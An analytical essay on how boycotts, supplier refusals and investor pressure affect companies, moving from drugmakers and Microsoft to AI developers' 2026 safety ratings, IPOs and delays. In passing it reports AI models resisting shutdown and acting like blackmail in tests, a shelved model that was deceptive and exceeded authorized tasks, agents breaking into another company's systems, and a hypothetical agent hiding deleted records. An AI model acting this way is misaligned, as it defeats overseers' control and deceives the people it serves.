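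Pfizer would sell seven of its drugs only to buyers who agreed not to resell them for executions. It asked states to stop using its products this way, a much smaller demand than ending the death penalty.

Ohio postponed all of its executions until at least 2017 because it could not get lethal injection drugs, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. According to the article, the few states that used a single drug would probably see little effect.

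Other states prepared to kill prisoners by different means. Inquirer's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016) reports that Tennessee allowed the electric chair in 2014, and that Utah approved firing squads and Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas the following year. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen in 2024. Some states also turned to secret drug suppliers, and the Death Penalty Information Center notes that some of them were illegal.

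Drug companies largely succeeded in keeping their medicines out of execution chambers. The refusals were less successful at ending executions, even though every approved manufacturer took part, because states can execute prisoners by methods that don't require medicine.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Human Rights Watch (2025) called this "an important first step".

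By then the recordings had probably been gone for weeks, and there is no sign that the surveillance stopped. The *Guardian*, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved them within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not comment. The digital rights group EFF had asked Amazon and Google about their own human rights commitments and got no substantive answer.

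Microsoft had trouble finding out what its customer was doing. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the investigators had read the company's own accounts and emails but not the customer's files. He thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources knew things Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments. A cloud company that wrote safety conditions into an AI developer's contract would have the same trouble checking whether the developer met them.

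Employees had also protested, and about a dozen had been fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. Smith acknowledged that many staff cared about the issue but credited the newspaper with informing the investigation. The protests may have made Microsoft investigate sooner, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

### Physicists and "Star Wars"

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called "Star Wars", was President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking scientists to sign a pledge not to seek or accept SDI research money. The physicists wanted Congress to stop supporting the program. Signers warned in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that taking part would lend a university's name to "a program of dubious scientific validity".

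The campaign grew quickly. By September 1986 more than 6,500 scientists had signed, including 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*.

SDI could still find researchers. Its science office had received about 3,000 inquiries in 1985 after it began recruiting academics. Physics Today reported that at Cornell, where the pledge began, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in contracts. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles later described a Cornell engineer who used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals and did not think of the work as shooting down missiles.

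The number of signatures also overstates how much work the program lost, because many signers would never have applied for its money. If one in ten would have applied, the pledge kept about 650 people from applying.

Reagan had planned to spend $26 billion over five years, and Congress provided roughly $15 billion. Annual spending still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3.5 billion in 1988. The physicists' pledge may have added to Congress's doubts, but Congress was also worried about the budget deficit and arms control, and it had other expert advice that the shield would not work. The budget figures can't separate the pledge's effect from these other influences.

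Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signers' concern about the program's goals but urged extreme caution in restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues.

### Medical authors and arms fairs

Reed Elsevier published *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, and also ran five arms fairs. In March 2007, 138 academics asked it to give up the fairs, and the Royal College of Physicians and *The Lancet*'s own editorial board soon did the same, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Campaigners praise Reed Elsevier’s decision to ditch arms fairs*. Some academics promised to send no papers to the company's journals until it agreed. The *BMJ*, a rival journal, urged researchers to withhold their most important trials. *The Lancet*'s editor opposed a boycott because it would hurt the journal.

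On June 1, three months after the academics' letter, Reed Elsevier announced that it would leave the defence exhibitions business. In *Defence exhibitions sector exit* (2007), the company's chief executive said the exhibitions had performed well but that growing numbers of "important customers and authors" were concerned about them.

Investors had also been selling their shares. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust sold nearly £2 million worth in February, and 3BL Media reports that the fund manager F&C sold its holding over the issue too. But the authors probably mattered more, since a medical journal depends on researchers who can take their best work elsewhere, and the chief executive had no obvious reason to mention authors if shareholders were the real problem.

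Reed Elsevier also had little to lose. The fairs brought in about 0.5% of its turnover, roughly £25 million a year, and their reputation threatened a much larger publishing business. But not all of the fairs closed. Clarion Events bought the best known, London's DSEi, in 2008, and it still takes place every two years.

Academics who refuse tobacco money have had less leverage. In 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International had promised about $80 million a year. The foundation funded other researchers. The deans' refusal may have denied the company some respectability, but it gave the company little reason to sell fewer cigarettes.

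### Concentration, clarity and cost

| Refusal | Could the target find a substitute? | What did the refusers want? | What did the target do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | Hard for card payments, though advertising income continued | No illegal videos | Deleted 79% of its videos within a week |
| Amazon and Apple | Yes for hosting, no for the iPhone app store | Effective removal of violent posts | Wrote new rules within about five weeks |
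| Drug makers | Yes, other methods and secret suppliers | No executions with their drugs | Delayed some executions and changed methods |
| Microsoft | Yes, other cloud companies | No mass surveillance of civilians | Apparently moved the data before the cutoff |
| Physicists | Yes, engineers and other scientists | An end to the program | Continued with a smaller budget than planned |
| Medical authors | Hard for a leading journal | An end to the arms fairs | Announced its exit within three months |

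Targets changed fastest when they had few substitutes for what they stood to lose. The number of suppliers that refuse is a poor guide to how easily a target can replace them. All 25 approved drug makers refused to supply executions and states still had other options, while two card companies were enough to put Pornhub under severe pressure. Only a few companies can make frontier AI chips, so the chips are more like card payments than web hosting.

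A clear demand helps when the target can meet it without giving up much. Reed Elsevier knew exactly what the authors wanted and could comply by giving up half a percent of its turnover. The physicists' demand was just as clear, but to meet it Reagan would have had to abandon one of his main defense policies. Pornhub made the most expensive change, even though no one had publicly promised that card payments would resume. It may also have been trying to protect its advertising income or avoid prosecution.

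None of the suppliers gave up much by refusing. Pornhub and Parler were tiny customers for Visa and Amazon, states bought very small amounts of Pfizer's drugs, and Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, including its cybersecurity work. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a cloud company would turn away a customer as large as Anthropic. The scientists had more at stake personally, because a grant or a paper in *The Lancet* can establish a career, but many of them could get money or publish elsewhere.

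### How often boycotts succeed

Failed refusals, like failed divestment campaigns, are easy to forget, because newspapers rarely report that a dozen engineers turned down a contract and nothing changed.

Studies of consumer boycotts partly correct for this by counting failures too. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) covers 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies, launched by US campaigners between 1990 and 2005 and reported in national newspapers. King cites earlier estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that campaigners said reinforced racial stereotypes, and announced plans to do more business with minority-owned companies.

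Even a success rate of a quarter is too high for boycotts in general, since the count included only those that reached a national newspaper. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, think companies probably did nothing about boycotts that got no coverage. If there were three unreported boycotts for every reported one, and all the unreported ones failed, the success rate would be about 6%.

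Boycotts seem to work through a company's reputation more than its sales. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) describes research that used card payments and counts of people entering stores to study more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. After bad news about a company's social or environmental conduct, stores often lost less than one visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In many places, new shoppers replaced those who stayed away. There are exceptions, such as Target, whose sales have not recovered from a dispute over its LGBTQ merchandise.

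Share prices react a little more. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that King found that prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott began and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. King excluded days when the company had other major news, such as an earnings report. But investors may have been reacting to the misconduct that provoked the boycott rather than the boycott.

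*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that media coverage also predicts which companies give in. But the coverage may not be what makes them give in, because shocking conduct attracts reporters and is harder for a company to defend.

Many companies respond to boycotts with good publicity instead of reform. McDonnell and King compared 221 boycotted companies with others of similar size and reputation that had been issuing about as many press releases on their good deeds. In the six months after a boycott began, the average number of these releases rose from 2.4 to 3.4 for the boycotted companies and fell from 2.6 to about 2.4 for the others. None of the boycotted companies' releases mentioned the boycott. An AI developer boycotted over untested models could likewise announce a donation to schools without doing any more testing than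 before.

Promises to reform are not much more reliable. On Kellogg Insight's podcast *The Insightful Leader* (2021), King describes research on companies under pressure to make their products safer. More of these companies announced new safety policies than carried them out, often because they lacked the internal support or expertise.

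## Investors and AI developers: ratings, exclusions and votes

Investors who want to avoid unsafe AI developers need someone to rate the developers' safety, and by 2026 several organizations were trying to do so. That year, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic both sold shares to the public for the first time, and each listing was the largest in history at the time. Some investors refused to buy the shares, though not always because they were worried about AI.

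### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies US-style letter grades. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an edition about every six months. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts studied the public record of nine companies and any answers the companies gave to a survey.

The experts used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's written rules for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point.

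| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it. But Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Meta's rose, so an investor who looked only at overall grades would have missed the retreat.

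Legal deadlines are at least as likely an explanation for Meta's better grade as pressure from the December edition. The institute publishes the Index partly to put pressure on companies' reputations, but Meta was also one of five companies that published or updated safety frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. xAI's grade fell even though it also published or updated a framework.

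The Index also goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July grades on June 3, 2026. An investor who used those grades in December would have relied on ratings that didn't account for Anthropic's September promise to give outside evaluators access, or for most of the period in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### A cut-off of C

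Suppose a fund will hold only developers with an overall grade of C or better (a score of at least 2.0). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pass. The fund excludes Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so it has to sell any shares it owns in Meta, Alibaba and SpaceX.

Google DeepMind passes by only 0.01. If all seven experts graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, its score would be based on 42 grades. If one expert had graded it one full letter lower in one domain, its score would have been about 1.99, and the fund would have had to sell Alphabet, one of the world's largest companies. Outsiders can't check how close the experts came to this because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A fund could reduce the risk of trading on such small differences by excluding a company only after its score falls below 1.8 and readmitting it only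 when its score rises above 2.2.

Meta is the closest company below the threshold and needs another 0.68 points to reach it. If the six domains count equally, which roughly fits the published grades, Meta has to gain a total of about 4.1 points across them. It could do this by matching Anthropic's scores in two domains and OpenAI's in a third.

| Domain | Meta's grade | Grade it would need | Points gained |
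|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C− | B− | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | B | 1.7 |
| Information sharing | D+ | B− | 1.4 |

One sixth of 4.1 is about 0.68, which takes Meta to 2.00. (The letter grades hide small differences, so this is approximate.)

The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta set measurable danger levels in its safety framework, arrange audits of the framework, and protect whistleblowers better, since Meta has enforced an agreement that stops people from criticizing it. The institute thinks these changes need only modest effort. They would mostly raise Meta's scores for frameworks and governance. In the example, matching Anthropic's scores in both areas would bring Meta's overall score to only 1.77, so Meta would also have to publish much more about its models.

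Meta could then pass with an F in existential safety and a D− for current harms. The fund would have rewarded Meta for better rules and more openness, which are worth having, even though the company still had no credible plan for controlling very capable AI. The fund could prevent this by also requiring at least a D in existential safety. The same three companies would pass, and Meta would have to improve where it is weakest. A minimum of C in that domain would exclude all nine companies, and because none scores above D+, the standard would be too far out of reach to give them much reason to try to meet it.

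The same three companies would also have passed a cut-off of C in December 2025, so no company crossed it. With a cut-off of D, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek would have passed in December and failed in July, and a fund using it could have told each of them what it had to regain.

### Other ratings, and how far they disagree

Researchers at the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs are developing a different kind of threshold. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) defines "Silicon Boundaries" as the points at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The idea comes from planetary boundaries, the limits that environmental scientists set on damage such as climate change. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026), a set of slides from March, groups more than 30 possible boundaries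 into nine categories. The subjects include mental health, democracy and financial markets.

By October the framework had 45 boundaries. Caldecott, who helps lead the project, reports in a draft assessment that Anthropic directly touches on at least 20 of them. Touching on a boundary does not mean breaching it. A careful company that sells AI to schools, banks and armies may touch on more boundaries than a reckless laboratory with no customers.

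The framework does not yet set a pass mark for investors to use, and investors may not agree on one. Caldecott and colleagues list 15 questions on which investors disagree. Five concern frontier AI, including whether to slow progress and whether developers should accept independent audits. An investor who mainly fears losing control of AI might refuse to invest in a developer that rejects audits, while one who mainly fears losing the benefits of AI might prefer that developer because it moves faster.

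Commercial ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are easier for funds to use because many already buy them. These ratings usually estimate how much ESG problems could damage a company's finances. A developer could therefore get a poor rating because its founders are hard to remove, or a good one while endangering people outside the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, reported worries about Anthropic's governance, transparency, business model and finances. Investors can't judge how well Anthropic tests its models from a "high risk" label of this kind.

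ESG raters also disagree with each other. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same thing in different ways. For example, one might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Most of the rest arose because agencies chose different things to measure.

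Ratings of AI companies also depend on how the rater weights each category. In the AI Safety Index, Meta scores higher overall than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but on current harms it gets a D− and they each get a C−. An investor who cared mostly about current harms would rank both Chinese companies above Meta.

| Assessment | What it covers | Result for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | The company's safety practices | C+, the best of nine |
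| Silicon Boundaries | The company's possible effects on society | Touches on at least 20 of 45 boundaries |
| ESG label reported by Johnson | Environmental, social and governance risks | High risk |

Investors could instead look at how the models behave. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a tracker launched in December that compares leading models working as autonomous agents. The differences in safety were large, and the models that anyone can download did worst. A developer can't raise its score by rewriting a policy, but it could train a model to do well on the test. A model's good behavior is also little evidence that the company could protect it from theft.

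### Danish pension funds and SpaceX

SpaceX offered more than 555 million shares at $135 each in June 2026, enough to raise about $75 billion. B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026) reports that several Danish pension companies declined to buy shares. Velliv formally excluded the company. PFA, Pædagogernes Pension, AkademikerPension and Danica also refused, while Sampension left the choice to its outside fund manager.

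Velliv's head of sustainable investments, Ulla Bendiktson, gave two main reasons. Velliv disliked the combination of SpaceX's high valuation and the way the shares were coming to market, and it worried that shareholders would have very little influence. B.T. reports that several of the other pension companies had similar doubts. None of the reasons B.T. reports concerned AI safety.

Velliv could have cited a safety reason. xAI had a D in the latest Index at the time. A month after the listing, its grade dropped to an F, and the Future of Life Institute said there was no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. An exclusion based on the share of revenue from AI might have missed SpaceX, because most of its revenue comes from its Starlink satellite internet service.

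The investors' reasons determine what SpaceX would have to do to win them back. If the share price halved, Velliv's objection to the valuation might disappear even if xAI had stopped testing its models. Giving shareholders more votes would answer the other objection. It would also help investors who care about safety, but only if they used the votes for that purpose.

The refusals were probably too small to hurt SpaceX in any case. If the five companies would otherwise have bought $500 million of shares in total, their refusals removed buyers for less than 1% of the offer.

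### Anthropic's record listing

Anthropic's listing in November was a better test of whether safety worries would deter investors, because those worries were widely reported. Its prospectus warned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) notes that the prospectus also described models that had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

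SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale, and on November 10 SOC urged prospective investors to be cautious. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to the stock market. The investor David Sacks, a prominent supporter of faster AI development, wanted the listing paused until someone investigated the claims of the researcher who resigned in September.

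The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the best-known protest. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before trading began, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to gain power. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers included campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

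In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) summarizes CAIS's case against Anthropic. The company warns that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, but it presents its progress toward building them as an advantage to investors. In February it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. CAIS also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after the researcher's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and that it had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it should slow down or add safeguards. When trading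 opened, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control.

Both sides can find support in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic has the best overall grade, which fits its claim to be more careful than its rivals. But the experts also want the company to reverse the February change to the policy it cites in its defense. The critics and the Index are not fully independent of each other. David Krueger, one of the seven experts, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, both signed the statement.

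Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The price closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17. The same shares would have cost about $13.9 billion more at that price, so anyone who stayed away was easy to replace. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the protest, so the protest may still have lowered demand, but not by enough to stop the price from rising.

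The statement also gave Anthropic little reason to change, because its signatories never said what the company would have to do to win their approval. They could have promised to withdraw their objection if Anthropic restored its pause commitment, as Reed Elsevier's authors promised to return once the publisher gave up its arms fairs. The signatories might have struggled to agree on such a promise, since some want AI development stopped and others want it accelerated.

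No similar test of OpenAI was possible, because it remained a private company. A fund that objects to OpenAI has no shares to sell on the stock market. The fund can decline an invitation to join a private funding round, or avoid companies that own part of OpenAI, such as Microsoft.

### Voting against founders

One of the signatories was Oliver Hart, who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*, which found that voting usually works better than selling. At Anthropic, voting is unlikely to work because outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public.

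This arrangement can protect safety as well as weaken outside pressure for it. Amodei said when trading opened that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders could refuse shareholders who wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model for profit, but they could also refuse shareholders who wanted more testing. Outside investors therefore have to trust the founders' judgment, which the critics say they should not do.

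Alphabet has a similar structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of the votes, so the shareholder proposal that Norway's fund backed in June 2026 could not pass without their support. Norway has suspended new exclusions, but its fund can still vote for such proposals.

When founders control most of a company's votes, a proposal can lose even though most other shareholders support it. Suppose the founders have 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal to let outsiders test every model before release. If the proposal gets 30% of all votes, it loses heavily, but it has won about 61% of the votes the founders don't hold (30 of the remaining 49 percentage points). Investors who want to influence the directors should publish that percentage along with the overall result.

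Investors can also make requests together without a vote. Caldecott reports that in October 2026 a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets asked companies that develop or use AI to publish principles and policies, have their boards oversee AI, show that they carry out their policies and assess the effects. The request for evidence is the most useful, since companies often fail to follow their own policies.

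The coalition did not say what the policies should contain. At a large investor conference that month, Caldecott also heard many calls for AI policies but little about their content. A developer could meet most of the expectations with a published policy that lets it release a model after two days of testing, a board committee that approves the policy, and a report showing that every test lasted two days.

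The Index contains more specific requests that the coalition could adopt. For instance, the Future of Life Institute says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without top executives' approval, so investors could ask Alphabet to name that person or committee. They could also ask OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Neither company would have to give up a product. Outsiders could check the written rules, but would find it harder to learn whether the companies followed them.

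A request this specific would also make it easier to tell whether investors had any influence. If investors asked Alphabet in January for a named person with the power to stop a release, and Alphabet appointed one in June, the request would at least be a plausible cause. Investors who had asked only for "strong governance" could claim credit for almost any change.

### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

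This is stronger evidence of a change in safety behavior than a new policy would have been. But OpenAI did not give up sales for long, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Investors' refusals are an unlikely cause. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares for funds to sell. Its private backers could have pressed for caution behind the scenes, but they stood to gain from a successful release.

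OpenAI's own explanation is more convincing, partly because caution also made business sense. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy up a customer database will probably cancel its contract if the agent deletes records without permission and then hides the mistake. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions, especially after its agents had broken into another company's systems earlier in the year. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but it might have tightened them because of that break-in, fear of lawsuits or its own research.

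A general boycott of AI shares would, if anything, have made the delay slightly less attractive, because waiting for profits costs more when capital is more expensive. If exclusion raised a 10% cost of capital by 4.8 basis points, delaying a model worth $1 billion by a month would cost only about $36,000 more. Investors who want developers to delay unsafe models would do better to promise support to developers that do so.

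### Anthropic's delayed training

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue.

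Anthropic's decision to postpone a huge training run may have had causes other than the critics' statement, including staff worries, earlier criticism and the company's own safety research. The delay came less than two weeks after the statement accused Anthropic of racing. But on the day the shares began trading, only a day after the statement came out, Amodei had already promised to pace training. Postponing a run of that size also takes planning, so Anthropic may have been considering it before the statement existed. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

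The share sale may have helped make the delay possible, because it supplied money that an exclusion would withhold. Anthropic had just raised a record sum, so it could afford to leave some of its computing power idle or use it for other work. A developer running out of money might have felt it had to start training at once and sell the result quickly. If this explanation is right, investors who bought shares did more to enable the delay than those who refused. Nobody has shown that money affected the decision, but this explanation is at least as plausible as the idea that a protest which failed to stop the sale changed the company's plans.

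Better evidence would be a record showing either that the decision was made before November 18, which would rule out the statement as its cause, or that executives changed the schedule in response to the statement. The outside evaluators to whom Anthropic promised employee-level access could perhaps find such evidence. They could also check that the training starts no earlier than January, which is hard to see from outside.

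Even if outside pressure caused the entire six-week delay, it may not have given the world much extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. One would expect a small effect when only one developer delays its main training run, while its smaller research continues and its rivals carry on.

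The estimate covers only time and leaves out the quality of the work Anthropic does while it waits. The delay could be worth far more than three days if the company used the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let thieves copy the model. If it made no important improvement, three days would be most of the benefit.

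## Researchers, employees and customers who refused AI developers

Researchers, employees and customers have sometimes told an AI developer exactly what they want it to change, which investors have rarely done. Several got a quick response, but it was usually a written promise, and the one Google made after a staff revolt in 2018 lasted less than seven years.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research center with Hanwha Systems, part of the group that Norway's fund had excluded over cluster munitions. Korean media reported that the center would develop autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human control. In response, more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, boycotted KAIST. According to Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech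 Institute* (2018), they refused to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing "killer robots" and promised that it would do no research on weapons of the kind the letter described. Toby Walsh, who organized the boycott, at first said that Shin had left "some questions unanswered", according to Crowder (2018), but called it off within days after consulting the other researchers.

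KAIST may not have changed its research, since Shin said he was only reaffirming the university's position. In their letter, the researchers did not ask KAIST to close the center or break with Hanwha, and the announcement that ended the boycott mentioned no inspections. The researchers got a public promise that they could hold KAIST to later, but if KAIST broke it, probably only someone inside the center would notice.

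Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott all of KAIST, a university, over one laboratory. But the boycott's breadth may be why it worked so fast. Even KAIST roboticists who had nothing to do with weapons stood to lose their foreign partners, which gave them a reason to complain to the university's president. An equally broad boycott of an AI developer would have a serious drawback, because it would also cut off the company's safety researchers.

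### Refusing Google's money

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute with the company, which wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files outside the company.

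Academics began refusing Google's money soon afterwards. VentureBeat reported that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that Gebru had co-founded, suspended Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, an assistant professor in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. The company had made more than 6,500 grants in 15 years, and a spokesperson said Stark was the first person to refuse one, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*. Queer in AI and Widening NLP, two groups that promote diversity in the field, also refused Google's money. They had received $20,000 and $15,000 from it in the previous year, according to The Next Web.

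Google changed some of its rules, but it announced the changes on February 19, before any of these refusals. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and Google would more than double its staff working on employee retention, according to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that Google also promised clearer rules for research on "sensitive topics" and a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, so that most papers would need no extra vetting.

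Pressure from employees better explains these changes, since nearly 2,700 of them signed a letter supporting Gebru. The sums that academics refused meant little to Google. Their refusals could still have hurt its reputation with potential hires, but Google had no clear way to win the academics back. Stark said he might work with Google again once its leaders had "addressed the harms they've caused", which is too vague to show what Google would have to do.

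FAccT's refusal did not last. Its steering committee voted against Google and Meta as sponsors in 2022, but that year the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google. By 2025 its sponsors included Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now states that taking an organization's money does not mean endorsing its values or actions.

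One reason is that the conference needed the companies' money far more than the companies needed the conference. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) calculate that the essentials of the 2022 conference cost $386,500, while registration fees brought in $187,000. DeepMind gave $75,000, about a tenth of the conference's income. In addition, 18 of the 72 members of the committee that judged the sponsors had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, acknowledged his own conflict of interest.

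Barocas and Hildebrandt considered using an outside organization's ratings to choose sponsors but decided against it. They thought any threshold would be hard to justify, and that a company meeting detailed criteria could use its acceptance to claim legitimacy. They also noticed that the committee had rejected companies that had recently been in the news but accepted similar ones.

These are good objections to rating a whole company, but FAccT could instead have announced in advance that it would refuse money from any company that stops its researchers from publishing critical work. That rule would have been easier for volunteers to apply than a full rating, and Google would have known what to change.

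### Project Maven and the promise that followed

Google's staff had more success in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, partly to help identify targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking for a policy that Google would never "build warfare technology", according to The Quint, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

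The petition and resignations are a likely cause of both decisions, because the staff had asked for almost exactly what Google did. But Google promised less than they had demanded. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, so it could still sell general-purpose software to the military.

Leaving Maven also cost Google little and did not stop the project. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that the contract was worth a few million dollars and that Palantir took it over. Palantir's Maven work has since grown to $13 billion.

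| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| December 2022 | Won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
| February 2025 | Removed the 2018 promise |
| February 2026 | Left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms |
| April 2026 | Agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks |

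Google's promise not to build weapons lasted almost six years and eight months. When Google removed it, two senior executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anyone could have seen that a contract to build a weapon broke the old rule, whereas the new one leaves Google to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

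Google still showed some restraint after its written promise ended. It told the government it was leaving the drone contest for lack of resources, but records Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The company may have kept a rule against building weapons directly, or it may have thought drone swarms would look especially bad.

### Why the 2026 revolt failed

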